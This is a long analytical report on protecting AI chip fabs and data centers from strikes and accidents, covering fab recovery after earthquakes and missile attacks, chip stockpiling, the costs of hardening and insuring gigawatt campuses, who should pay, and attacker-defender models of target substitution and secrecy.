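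Samsung's losses in Texas were large even though it had some warning. Austin's utility told big customers to shut down because the state was short of electricity, and Samsung prepared its machines and wafers. Production still wasn't close to normal until the end of March. A fab has so much to lose because its wafers take months to finish. If a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month and each takes three months, it has 150,000 in progress at any time.

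TSMC recovered from earthquakes much faster. According to its statement in TrendForce, it had more than 70 percent of its equipment running within 10 hours of the April 2024 earthquake, and all of it by the end of the third day. The fabs kept their power, and their most expensive lithography machines were undamaged. The January 2025 earthquake was weaker but closer, and TSMC evacuated staff and stopped production. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* reports that the earthquake may have affected up to 20,000 unfinished wafers. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage but had to scrap some wafers. Production returned to normal within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). The table's two loss figures come from TSMC's annual report.

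These earthquakes suggest that a well-built fab could survive the shaking from a near miss. Tom's Hardware reports level 5 tremors at the science park in southern Taiwan. On Taiwan's scale, level 5 starts at a ground speed of about 15 centimeters a second, some 50,000 times what the most sensitive machines can tolerate while working. Tsybulska cites a Radio Liberty report that a serious shock to the building makes it impossible to keep running a cleanroom, even without a direct hit. That claim seems too strong, at least for Taiwan's fabs, which stopped for days and then recovered. But an explosion shakes a building more sharply than an earthquake and can also let in dust and start fires.

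The accident at Intel's Kiryat Gat fab did more harm than either earthquake. In mid-October 2026, the neck of a gas cylinder exploded as workers unloaded it from a truck, killing two people and injuring a third, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel's chip plant* reports that the fire involved a toxic gas that fabs use to clean their machines. Intel closed the whole fab for two weeks, then had to check which unfinished wafers it could still use. Globes calls this the worst documented damage at any Intel factory.

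Intel expected the closure to cost about $300 million in the fourth quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* puts the lost revenue at about $600 million over two quarters, with fewer server chips reaching customers until early 2027. Such a large loss from a single cylinder gives fab owners a reason to keep gas deliveries and storage well away from the main building, even if they never expect a war.

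### Strikes on Russian chip plants

Ukraine has attacked Russian plants that make chips for missiles, and these attacks are the only recent evidence of what weapons do to a working fab. Ukraine hit one of the plants, Kremniy El in the western city of Bryansk, at least seven times. The plant is about 100 kilometers from the border and had 1,700 to 1,800 workers.

Drone attacks stopped production at the Russian chip plant only temporarily. In January 2025, six drones damaged its special energy supplies and a warehouse of finished products, according to The Insider's *Major Russian chip manufacturer suspends production following Ukrainian drone attack*. The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025) adds that the attack disrupted the plant's assembly lines. Another raid in April 2025 caused a large fire, according to Kyiv Post's *Storm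 Shadow Missiles Smash Russian Chip Plant Linked to Iskander*. Tsybulska, who runs a Ukrainian NGO, writes that none of the six drone attacks on the plant did critical damage.

Cruise missiles did far more damage. On March 10, 2026, at least five hit a main production building and damaged its roof and probably its floors, according to satellite analysis in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant*. OSW's *Ukraine launches massed drone attacks on Russia. Day 1483 of the war* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff expected production to stop for about six months. Tsybulska cites analysts who expect recovery to take years, because sanctions prevent Russia from buying new equipment and the makers of some old Soviet machines no longer exist. Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk* describes the plant's capacity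 more cautiously, as "significantly reduced."

The only account from inside the plant comes from ATESH, a pro-Ukrainian partisan group. It reported that production had stopped and that workers were trying to restore it, according to Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike*. It is unclear whether the plant has restarted since. Nearly everyone who has publicly assessed the damage is on Ukraine's side, and Russia has said little.

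Ukraine also used cruise missiles to strike a chip plant in Voronezh on June 22, 2026. The regional governor confirmed severe damage and at least five deaths but did not say how long repairs would take, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026). TechNews, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the main production building was badly damaged and that the plant would struggle to restart. In October, missiles reportedly hit an electronics plant in Oryol, according to Murdoch's *Russian plant supplying components for Iskander missiles reportedly struck* (2026).

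These plants are a rough guide to what would happen at a leading fab. Kremniy El mass-produced chips with 500-nanometer features, which the leading companies moved beyond in the 1990s. Its machines were cheaper and less delicate than TSMC's, which suggests that a modern fab would be damaged more by the same hit. But unlike Russia, TSMC could buy replacements, though it might wait a long time for them.

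The strikes on Russian plants also show why a fab needs shelters for its staff. The Voronezh governor said most workers reached shelter in time and were unharmed, although the building was damaged. In Bryansk, the missiles hit during a shift change, according to Frontliner. Officials acknowledged seven deaths, including one plant employee, while residents' unverified estimates ranged from 17 to 200 workers killed. A fab that loses many of its engineers may need years to train replacements, even if its machines survive.

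### Future chips and current computing

Destroying a data center eliminates its computing capacity immediately, while destroying a fab leaves existing data centers running but eventually stops the supply of new chips. The delay can be several months, because wafers finished before the attack still have to go through assembly and testing.

The later loss can be much larger. A gigawatt of current racks contains up to 720,000 Nvidia chips, each made from two large pieces of silicon. A wafer holds about 60 such pieces. If 45 of them work, the gigawatt needs roughly 30,000 wafers. A fab that processed 30,000 wafers a month and made only these chips could supply the main processors for a new gigawatt site every month. Closing it for three years would eliminate the processors for up to 36 sites, unless other fabs made up the difference.

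The effect also depends on how fast computing is growing. If AI computing doubled every ten months, a year without new chips would leave the world with about 43 percent of the AI computing it would otherwise have had. If computing were hardly growing, the same interruption would matter much less, because most chips last for years.

### Air defense in Taiwan and Israel

Since governments can't easily bury or split up their fabs, they rely on air defense. A weapon that gets through matters more at a fab than at a data center with separate halls, because a single hit on the cleanroom could stop the entire production line. Russia's experience with refineries is discouraging. Since about December 2025, it has placed short-range air defenses at almost all its refineries within 1,500 kilometers of Ukraine, but they cannot reliably protect a site from drones, according to Conflict Intelligence Team's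 *Dispatch Mar 9-13 2026* (2026).

Taiwan plans a layered system called T-Dome to protect the island from Chinese aircraft, drones and missiles. Many of its fabs stand near large cities, so defending the cities would also protect the fabs. But *Enemy within?* (Chung, 2026) reports that the opposition-controlled legislature cut the special defense budget from NT$1.25 trillion to NT$780 billion (about $24 billion) in May 2026. The cut removed funding for Strong Bow, a Taiwanese interceptor for ballistic missiles, and may delay T-Dome to 2028. Without Strong Bow, Taiwan will depend more on Patriot missiles, which are already scarce.

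Even a perfect air defense could not keep Taiwan's fabs running through a long blockade. The island imports nearly all its fuel, gets almost half its electricity from natural gas, and stores only enough gas for a couple of weeks.

Israel already has the kind of system Taiwan wants. Iron Dome stops rockets, David's Sling stops larger missiles and Arrow stops ballistic missiles, and together they cover the whole country, including Kiryat Gat. Globes reports that Intel had feared a missile from Iran or Gaza would strike the fab, but the worst damage there came from the gas cylinder. The fab's survival is weak evidence of how it would fare against an enemy determined to destroy it, because nobody has published how many missiles flew toward it. Intel evidently accepts the risk, since it has resumed building a second fab at the site, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Intel возобновил работы по строительству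 нового завода в Кирьят-Гате* (2026).

### Fabs in other countries

The most practical way to disperse chip production is to build complete fabs in several countries. TSMC has fabs in Arizona and Japan and is building one in Germany. The Japanese and German fabs are for older types of chips, so they would do little to replace lost AI processors. Samsung is building in Texas, and Intel makes advanced chips in Arizona and Ireland.

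In 2022, South Korea had about 31 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors and Taiwan had the rest, according to a 2024 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The report projected that the share outside Taiwan would reach 53 percent by 2032, including 28 percent in the United States. If the change were steady, about 40 percent would be outside Taiwan now. The share is much lower for AI chips because their designers depend heavily on TSMC.

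In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States. Taiwan's government responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). One reason is that Taiwan hopes its technology will help deter China (Campbell, *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*, 2026). The policy may matter less for AI than it seems, because AI chips often use a process that is a generation old. In October 2025, Nvidia announced the first Blackwell AI chip wafer made in Arizona.

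Making chips in the United States costs more, but the difference is small for an AI company. Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5 and 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press reports suggest that the kind of wafer Blackwell uses costs around $17,000. At that price, the 30,000 wafers for a gigawatt site would cost about $510 million. Paying 20 percent more would add about $100 million, or 0.3 percent of the site's cost.

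Building a fab takes much longer than buying its chips. In 2006, an American advisory panel expected that over the next 10 to 20 years, the United States would keep enough fabs to meet its defense needs if supplies from East Asia failed, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). The panel reasoned that fabs cost about the same everywhere because most of the money goes into equipment, not wages. It underestimated how far production would move and did not foresee how heavily other governments would subsidize fabs.

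Fabs abroad also need suppliers nearby. Taiwan is raising $4 billion for an industrial park in Texas where smaller companies can support American chip production, according to *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas* (Tom's Hardware). Until such suppliers move, a war that stopped exports from Taiwan could also slow production in Arizona.

Moving work between fabs is also far slower than moving it between data centers. A chip designer that switches from TSMC to Samsung or Intel has to adapt its design to a different process, which can take a year or more. Even another TSMC fab needs time to qualify the product, and it will probably have little spare capacity. Foreign fabs would therefore mainly keep up the production they already handle.

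### Stockpiling chips

Countries can also store finished chips. The stock they need, measured in months of normal use, is

stock = share of supply lost × months until replacement

If an attack cut off 80 percent of supply for three years, the stock would have to equal about 29 months of normal supply (0.8 × 36). Few buyers could afford that. If the world installed a gigawatt of AI computing a month, 29 months of servers and networking would cost about $750 billion at Epoch AI's prices.

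Storing the processors before assembly would be far cheaper. At $17,000 a wafer, a 29-month supply would cost about $15 billion. But the owner would still need memory, other parts and a factory to assemble them, and a war might interrupt access to those too.

Stockpiling also takes chips away from people who want to use them now. If the industry set aside 5 percent of its output, it would need 20 months to save one month's supply. The stored chips would also lose value. If new chips offered 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, a chip stored for three years would provide less than half as much computing as a new one bought for the same price.

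Stockpiles have worked on a smaller scale. The Chinese company Huawei stored phone processors before American export controls cut it off from TSMC in 2020, and made them last about two years. Russia had stocks of missile components, according to a Euronews report that Tsybulska cites, so losing Kremniy El would affect it only gradually. A government that mainly wants to keep a 20-megawatt AI site running for its armed forces could buy a complete spare set of servers and networking equipment for about $520 million, and replace the set every few years as better chips appear.

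## What protection costs a commercial data center

A company has to earn back whatever it spends on protection. Whether it can do so depends on what its campus costs and earns, how long protection delays the opening, and how likely an attack is.

### The budget for a one-gigawatt campus

The property company JLL is a common source for building prices. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* cites it for a figure of roughly $12 million per megawatt, covering land, power and the building. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* gives a slightly lower world average of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025 and forecasts $11.3 million for 2026, excluding the computing equipment that tenants install. These prices are for air-cooled sites without land, and liquid cooling adds 10 percent, according to JLL's *2026 average data center construction costs in the largest global markets*.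 With liquid cooling, the 2026 forecast rises to $12.4 million, so $12 billion is a reasonable estimate for a gigawatt.

Servers and networking cost about twice as much. JLL puts them at up to $25 billion per gigawatt for AI, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion. Estimates for the whole campus vary more widely. Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt in late 2025 and later lowered that to $38 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. The cost depends heavily on the generation of chips. Nvidia puts its potential sales per gigawatt at about $25 billion for its Grace Blackwell systems and $40 billion for the newer Vera Rubin, according to SiliconANGLE.

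To compare buildings with chips, which wear out much sooner, Epoch AI converts each price into a yearly cost. It multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor, the share that the owner has to earn back each year to repay both the investment and the cost of capital:

factor = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Here *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *n* is the useful life in years. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking, and 0.13 for buildings. At a 9 percent cost of capital, those factors match useful lives of about 5.5 and 14 years.

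| Item | Price | Share of price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | $12 billion | 32% | $1.6 billion |
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | 68% | $6.2 billion |
| Electricity, staff and other running costs | – | – | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | 100% | $8.5 billion |

Electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of the running costs. The lifespan of the computing equipment has a far larger effect on the yearly total, which in Epoch AI's model rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

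Operators rarely publish their revenue per gigawatt. The one-gigawatt campus in the table has to bring in at least $8.5 billion a year to cover its costs, including the cost of capital. OpenAI's 2025 contract with Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, works out to roughly $13 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, the campus would make its owner a profit of about $4.5 billion a year.

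If protection doubled the $12 billion cost of the buildings, power and cooling, the price of the campus would rise by 32 percent. The yearly cost would rise by only 18 percent, because buildings last longer than chips and their cost is spread over more years. If the campus held $40 billion of Vera Rubin equipment, the same protection would raise its price by 23 percent.

### What a year of delay costs

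Each year of delay costs the owner a year's profit, or $4.5 billion in this example. If the owner has already spent half of the $12 billion for the buildings, it also pays about $0.5 billion in interest, for a total of about $5 billion. The remaining construction gets more expensive too, since construction prices rose 7 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, according to JLL.

The loss more than doubles, to around $11 billion, if the chips arrive before the hall is ready and $26 billion of servers and networking sits idle for a year. The idle equipment accounts for about $6.2 billion of that. The total already includes the aging of the chips, which would lose about $6 billion in value over that year if new ones improved by 30 percent.

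At $5 billion a year in lost profit, a delay of about two and a half years costs as much as doubling the price of the buildings. A deep underground site might open four to eight years later than one on the surface, which would cost $20 billion to $40 billion. Some of that profit is only postponed, because the buildings also wear out later. But computing is scarce now, and its price may have fallen by the time a delayed site opens.

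The average wait for a grid connection in the main markets exceeds four years, according to JLL. A company that has to wait that long could build a shallow bunker in the meantime without delaying the data center. A company that plans to start on its own gas turbines doesn't have that spare time.

### Air defense and duplicate power

Most other forms of protection are cheap compared with delay. The table shows each one-time cost as an annual cost, calculated with Epoch AI's factor for buildings.

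| Protection | One-time cost | Cost per year | Added to yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic counter-drone system | Up to a few million dollars | Under $1 million | Almost nothing |
| Two modern gun systems, with crews | $210 million | $35 million | 0.4% |
| One Patriot battery, without crews | $1.1 billion | $140 million | 1.7% |
| A second full set of power equipment | $4.8 billion | $620 million | 7% |
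| One year of delay | $5 billion | $650 million | 8% |
| Twice the cost of buildings, power and cooling | $12 billion | $1.6 billion | 18% |

The price of the basic system comes from two industry executives who spoke to Forbes. The cost estimate for the guns assumes 50 staff at $150,000 a year each. The estimate for duplicate power is the least certain because it assumes that electrical equipment accounts for 40 percent of the $12 billion. An owner who needed to keep only a tenth of the chips running could pay roughly a tenth as much.

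For air defense, companies have more trouble getting interceptors, and permission to fire them, than paying for them.

### When protection pays

Protection pays when the yearly chance of a strike, multiplied by the loss that protection would avoid, exceeds its yearly cost. The break-even chance is therefore

chance = yearly cost / (loss from a strike × share of the loss avoided)

If protection costs $12 billion, lasts 15 years and prevents 80 percent of a $50 billion loss from a strike, it costs $0.8 billion a year and saves $40 billion if a strike occurs. It therefore breaks even when the chance of a strike is 2 percent a year. If delay adds $10 billion to the cost, the yearly cost rises to $1.47 billion and the break-even chance to about 3.7 percent.

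That example leaves out the cost of capital, which nearly doubles the bill. With Epoch AI's factor, the same $12 billion costs $1.56 billion a year. If a strike destroyed a new campus, the owner would lose the $38 billion it had invested and about $9 billion in profit during two years of rebuilding. Preventing 80 percent of that $47 billion loss would save about $38 billion, so the break-even chance is 4.1 percent. One year of delay raises it to 5.9 percent. It would be higher still for a campus whose chips were halfway through their useful life, because the owner would have less to lose.

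Cheaper construction lowers the break-even threshold, but delay can raise it. A $2.6 billion concrete shell, in line with the price that bunker builder Larry Hall quotes, would break even at 0.9 percent if it also avoided 80 percent of the loss. A one-year delay would raise the threshold to 2.6 percent. A shallow bunker with its cooling outside would probably avoid less than 80 percent of the loss, so its threshold would be higher.

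Basic protection against drones is much easier to justify. A strike that destroyed transformers or cooling equipment and stopped the campus for six months would cost about $6.6 billion, nearly all of it in lost revenue. If the owner could halve that loss by spending $200 million on mesh, concrete and spare parts, the spending would break even at 0.8 percent. The $200 million is a guess, but it is probably high, since a concrete shelter for a large transformer in Ukraine costs about $3 million.

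### War insurance in the Gulf

Insurance prices roughly show how the market judges the risk. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Hoffman's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (2026), said that $100 million of war and terrorism cover in the Middle East cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million in early April, or 5 percent of the insured sum. S&P Global Ratings put the price for Gulf real estate higher, at about 6 to 8 percent of a property's value, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026). The peacetime price was well below 1 percent.

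Insurers also cut how much cover they would sell. Before the war, a developer could insure a single data center for up to $3 billion. By April, Peiser thought the limit was probably $100 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of the price of a gigawatt campus. Nobody was selling enough cover for a whole campus. At 5 percent, it would have cost $1.9 billion a year, more than the yearly cost of making the buildings twice as expensive.

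The market was still under strain in June. *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, an article by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, put insured losses at up to $3 billion and reported prices at several times their earlier level. Insurers had not left the region by September, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Data centres*, though that report is mainly about shipping and describes reinsurers as divided over how much Gulf risk to accept. New attacks could push prices up again. In November, Yemen's Houthi movement damaged a tower and nearby buildings in Riyadh's financial district, according to Insurance Journal's *Houthi Attack Damaged Buildings in Riyadh Financial District* (2026).

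Data center owners usually have no insurance against war damage unless they buy it separately. Tom Harper of the insurance broker Gallagher told Forbes that data center policies typically exclude war. According to Recamara's *Iran conflict seen as earnings event for insurers*, Fitch Ratings describes the same exclusion in standard property policies in general.

The largest campuses can't buy full insurance even against fires and storms. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of such a site at $20 billion to $30 billion. Snape's *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* reports that the biggest dedicated programs offer $3 billion to $3.5 billion, and that $10 billion of cover would take 40 or more insurers. Technology giants carry the rest of the risk themselves, often through captives, which are insurance companies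 they own. Developers with less money may get worse credit ratings on their debt.

Wide gaps between halls could make a campus easier to insure. Insurers prefer to cover the largest loss they expect from one event, while lenders usually want cover for the full value. If a campus has ten well-separated halls worth $3.8 billion each, the largest likely loss from a fire is one hall, which is close to what one insurance program can cover.

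### How location changes the answer

The break-even rule also shows how much an owner can sensibly spend at a given level of risk. The table applies it to protection that avoids 80 percent of a $47 billion loss.

| Yearly chance of losing the campus | Where it might apply | Most the owner should spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Far from any likely enemy | $145 million |
| 0.25% | The Gulf at prewar insurance prices | $720 million |
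| 1.2% | The Gulf with a war in one year out of five | $3.5 billion |
| 5% | The Gulf if the prices of April 2026 lasted | $14.5 billion |

The first row is a guess. The others treat Peiser's insurance prices as the chance of total loss, which probably overstates the risk to an average building because a premium also covers the insurer's costs and profit. But a famous AI campus may be a more likely target than an average building.

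Even in the Gulf, a company would struggle to justify doubling the cost of its buildings. April's prices would support it, but they were wartime prices, and a building lasts much longer than most wars. If war came in one year out of five, the average risk would be about 1.2 percent, well below the 4.1 percent needed to break even. Breaking even would require wartime risk in about four years out of five. Mesh, spares and concrete around vital equipment pay for themselves at much lower risk, so a Gulf operator should buy those first.

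In the United States, data center owners may have more reason to fear tornadoes than missiles. More than 40 percent of American data center capacity is in areas with significant to very high tornado risk, according to modeling by the reinsurer Swiss Re that Snape cites. Many campuses can already withstand the second-strongest class of tornado. A stronger roof protects against both, so owners can count avoided storm damage among its benefits. Some companies also already budget heavily for security. It can take up to 5 percent of construction costs, consultant John Bekisz told Forbes, or $600 million on a $12 billion project, which is close to what the prewar Gulf risk would justify.

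### Investors' reactions

The strikes made some investors doubt the Gulf but did not immediately stop construction there. Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg, told Axios that the region's huge bet on becoming an AI hub looked "in hindsight, like not a really great decision." In April, Epoch AI thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt AI investment in the Gulf but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of computing, according to a summary in its *AI energy use*.

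Industry sources told Forbes in the spring that they had seen no canceled projects. The Middle East then had about one gigawatt of data centers operating, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 gigawatts planned. The planned sites are the ones to watch because developers can still move or drop them cheaply. The UAE has so far chosen to redesign its large project rather than abandon it.

Companies that sell drone defenses gained business. The strikes on AWS prompted inquiries from data center operators to DroneShield and the radar maker Echodyne. DroneShield's market value had nearly quadrupled in a year, though part of that rise may predate the war.

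### Why companies spend too little

An owner pays for only part of the damage that an attack causes. Amazon refunded customers in the affected region for March, which cost it an estimated $150 million, according to Forbes. Banks and other customers that lost business bore most of their own losses. Suppose the destruction of a campus cost its owner $47 billion and the rest of the country another $20 billion. Protection costing $12 billion would then break even for the country if the annual chance of destruction were 2.9 percent, but for the owner only at 4.1 percent. Between those two figures, the company would sensibly refuse to buy protection that was worth its price to the country as a whole.

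The incentive can be divided further when a developer owns the building and its tenant owns the chips, as is often the case. The developer pays for the concrete, but most of the equipment inside belongs to the tenant. The tenant could pay higher rent for a stronger building, as long as both sides agree on how much safer it is.

The lack of war insurance has mixed effects on an owner's incentive to protect a data center. An owner without cover bears the loss itself, which should encourage it to spend more on protection. But insurers also inspect buildings, set standards and charge less for safer buildings, and they do none of this for a risk they don't insure. A project company that has borrowed most of its money may also spend too little on protection because its lenders would bear much of the loss, though those lenders could require protection as a condition of the loan.

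Competition may be the strongest reason not to spend on protection. A company that takes an extra year to protect a data center gives up about $5 billion and may lose customers to a rival that opened sooner. If there is no attack, its investors will see that the spending brought no return. Each company might be willing to protect its sites if all the others had to do the same, which is the best argument for a common standard. The United States has no such standard, and data center owners there mostly set their own physical security requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). As of April, the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new rules specific to data centers.

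### Who could pay

Operators are the obvious ones to pay for protection, because they choose the location and design and keep the profit. They can also afford it. Forecasters expect the five largest cloud providers to spend around $600 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Snape, and $12 billion is 2 percent of that. Making operators pay also discourages them from building in dangerous places. But an operator will spend only enough to limit its own losses, and it can't buy every kind of protection. Former cybercrime prosecutor Brian Levine told Bloomberg Government that a data center can do little to protect itself from a bomb dropped by an F-16.

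Customers could pay for protection through higher prices. Recovering an extra $1.6 billion a year would raise the cost of computing by 18 percent, or by 26 percent with a year of delay. Paying more makes sense for armed forces, hospitals or banks that need a particular site to keep working, and an operator could sell them space in a protected hall at a premium. Most other customers would choose a cheaper provider and keep a copy of their data in another region. Computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu described such a copy to Jones as the cheapest protection.

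The case for the state to pay for protection is strongest when an attack would hurt the whole country, and the state already controls air defense. Jones summarizes analyst Jesse Marks's argument that Gulf states should defend data centers as they have long defended oil refineries and desalination plants. A government can also pay for damage afterward, as Israel's does through a scheme for property losses directly related to war, according to Carrier Management (2026).

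State support has two drawbacks. Taxpayers would be helping some of the world's richest companies, and a company that expects compensation has less reason to protect itself. A government could reduce the second problem by compensating only owners who met a minimum standard of protection. It could also limit its spending to the capacity it would need in a war, which may be a small part of a commercial campus.

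An ally could share the risk when its companies own the site. The US government's International Development Finance Corporation already insures American investments in emerging markets against political violence. In 2026 it announced a $20 billion insurance program for ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026). The agency and the insurer Chubb raised the total to as much as $40 billion in April, Browne Jacobson reports. A similar program could keep American companies building in the Gulf. But insuring a single gigawatt campus would use up nearly all of a $40 billion limit, and data centers, unlike ships, can't leave a dangerous area. The program would also encourage companies to put scarce chips within Iran's range, at American taxpayers' risk.

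Some security experts want governments to treat data centers as critical infrastructure, a label for assets that a country can't do without. Britain did so in 2024. The label can bring threat warnings, priority in repairs and minimum standards for all competitors. Grant Geyer, an executive at Claroty, argues in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list* that a long outage would spread to hospitals, utilities and transportation. Claroty sells security products, so it would benefit from stricter standards.

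The label brings no funding by itself, however, and it depends on an agency with the staff to act on it. The American agency responsible for infrastructure security had begun to study how a data center failure would affect sectors such as health care. That work stopped during a government shutdown, according to Bloomberg Government. Standards also impose costs on every site, including those that nobody is likely to attack. A government could avoid much of that waste by applying the strictest rules only to the largest campuses or those with essential customers.

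Companies could also build on military land. In October 2025, the US Air Force invited companies to propose AI data centers on unused land at five of its bases. A base already has guards, fences and restricted airspace, and its commanders have more legal power than a private owner to act against drones. Permits may also come faster, which would offset some of the delay from stronger construction. But most American bases have no missile defenses of their own, and enemies plan to strike bases early in a war. The military could also take back the land or limit who enters. A company with mostly civilian customers would be moving their data next to a clear military target, so this arrangement suits computing for the armed forces better than an ordinary commercial cloud.

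## How protection changes which targets a rival picks

Protecting a data center may save it without preventing an attack, because the enemy can strike something else. Security researchers call this target substitution. The enemy may also attack the same target another way, such as with a cyberattack instead of a drone. If the enemy strikes another site, the owner benefits, but the country benefits only if that strike does less harm than the original would have.

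### The attacker-defender model

Researchers often study this problem as a game in which the defender moves first. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) assumes that the attacker sees how well each target is defended and then strikes one. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) considers an attacker who sees what the defender spends but doesn't know how vulnerable each target is.

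The attacker compares its expected gain from each target:

gain = *a* × *p* − *K*

Here *a* is the value of the target to the attacker, *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, and *K* is what the attacker loses by attacking, including the weapons, the damage from likely retaliation and whatever else it could have done with the same forces. The attacker strikes the target with the highest gain, or nothing if every gain is below zero.

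A target's value to an attacker may differ from what the defender would lose if it were destroyed. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) gives the example of the Statue of Liberty, whose fame could attract terrorists far more than the economic damage would justify. A famous AI campus could attract attackers for the same reason.

### An example with three targets

Suppose a country has three targets worth 100, 80 and 60 to both sides. The attacker can strike only one, has a 90 percent chance of success at each, and loses nothing by attacking. The expected losses are 90, 72 and 54, so the attacker strikes the first target.

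The defender now cuts an attack's chance of success at the first target to 50 percent, which lowers the expected loss there from 90 to 50. The attacker therefore switches to the second target, where the expected loss is 72. The defender saves 18, rather than the 40 it would have saved if the attacker had not switched.

More than half of that protection was wasted. The attacker would switch to the second target once the chance of success at the first fell below 72 percent, where the expected damage from attacking either is equal (100 × 0.72 = 80 × 0.9). Lowering that chance further, to 50 percent, did not reduce the expected loss.

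The defender should therefore protect the most attractive target only until it is no more attractive than the second, then protect both together until they are no more attractive than the third. The table compares these choices, assuming that each percentage point of protection costs the same at every target.

| Protection | Attacker's chance at first target (worth 100) | At second (80) | At third (60) | Expected loss |
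|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 40 points, all on the first target | 50% | 90% | 90% | 72 |
| 40 points, divided by the rule | 62% | 78% | 90% | 62 |
| 58.5 points, divided by the rule | 54% | 67.5% | 90% | 54 |

Dividing the same 40 points between two targets saves 28 instead of 18. But each further saving costs more, because the defender has to improve more targets at once. To reduce the expected loss by 1, it needs one point while only the first target matters and 2.25 points once the first two are equally attractive. When all three are, it needs

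1/100 + 1/80 + 1/60 ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points.

The first million dollars spent on protecting a site usually helps more than the tenth. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, apply Powell's approach to two sites with such diminishing returns. They prove that there is one best way to divide the defender's budget, and that it makes the expected loss equal at both sites unless the whole budget should go to one. In their example, spending *r* on a site reduces the chance of a successful attack to *e*⁻ʳ. If the sites are worth 100 and 80 and the budget is 2, the defender should spend 1.11 on the first and 0.89 on the second, which leaves an expected loss of about 33 at each.

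### When the attacker gives up, and when the defender loses

Protection works best when it makes every target unattractive. Suppose the attacker in the three-target example needs an expected value above 65 to justify an attack. If all 40 points go to the first target, the second still has an expected value of 72, so the attacker strikes it. Dividing the same points lowers the highest expected value to 62, and the attacker does not strike.

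But a higher cost of attacking doesn't always justify more protection. Bier points out that if the cost starts low, raising it makes protection more valuable, because a little more protection may now prevent the attack. If the cost is already very high, an attack is unlikely and further protection adds little, which is why countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

Protecting one target can also make the defender worse off, and Bier concludes that a site can be "too secure" compared with the others. Suppose the second target is a power station worth 80 to the attacker but 200 to the country, because hospitals depend on it. With no protection, the attacker strikes the first target and the country's expected loss is 90. If the defender cuts the chance of a successful strike there to 70 percent, the attacker moves to the power station and the expected loss doubles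 to 180. The defender would have done better to spend nothing, or to protect the power station as well.

### Secrecy and decoys

Bier and her co-authors find that a defender usually does better by showing its defenses than by hiding them. Visible protection at the most valuable targets can deter the attacker or steer it toward targets whose loss would do less harm. Secrecy helps mainly when the defender has spent its money badly. In the three-target example, a defender with all 40 points on the first target would want to hide them. An attacker unaware of the defenses would still strike there, for an expected loss of 50 instead of 72 if they were visible. This works only if the attacker can't guess how the defender spends its money.

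Powell gives a stronger reason for secrecy, which is that spending more on the weakest site may reveal that it is weak. In his model, this danger generally outweighs the benefit of the extra protection, so the defender should spend as if it didn't know which sites were weak. The exception is when weak sites are easier to improve than strong ones.

A new bunker may also reveal how much the owner values its contents. The UAE may put its most sensitive data inside mountains, and an enemy that notices the tunnels could guess what they are for. Owners can't do much to hide construction from satellites, but they have more control over what they reveal about spare parts, backup sites and the work each building does.

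Secrecy is more useful for defenses that the owner can't divide. Suppose a country has three equal sites and one mobile air defense unit, which cuts the chance of a successful attack from 90 to 30 percent at the site it guards. An enemy that knows where the unit is can strike another site with a 90 percent chance of success. If the unit moves unpredictably, the enemy's chance falls to 70 percent, the average of 90, 90 and 30. Bier makes the same argument for keeping secret which flights carry air marshals.

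Decoys work only if the attacker can't tell them from the real target. If the most valuable of the three targets had two perfect copies, a single strike would have a 30 percent chance of destroying the real one. But the attacker could switch to the second target, so the decoys would save 18, the same as the concrete did. A convincing copy of a gigawatt campus would need power lines, cooling equipment and a lot of waste heat. Hiding a store of spare transformers would be far cheaper than copying a campus.

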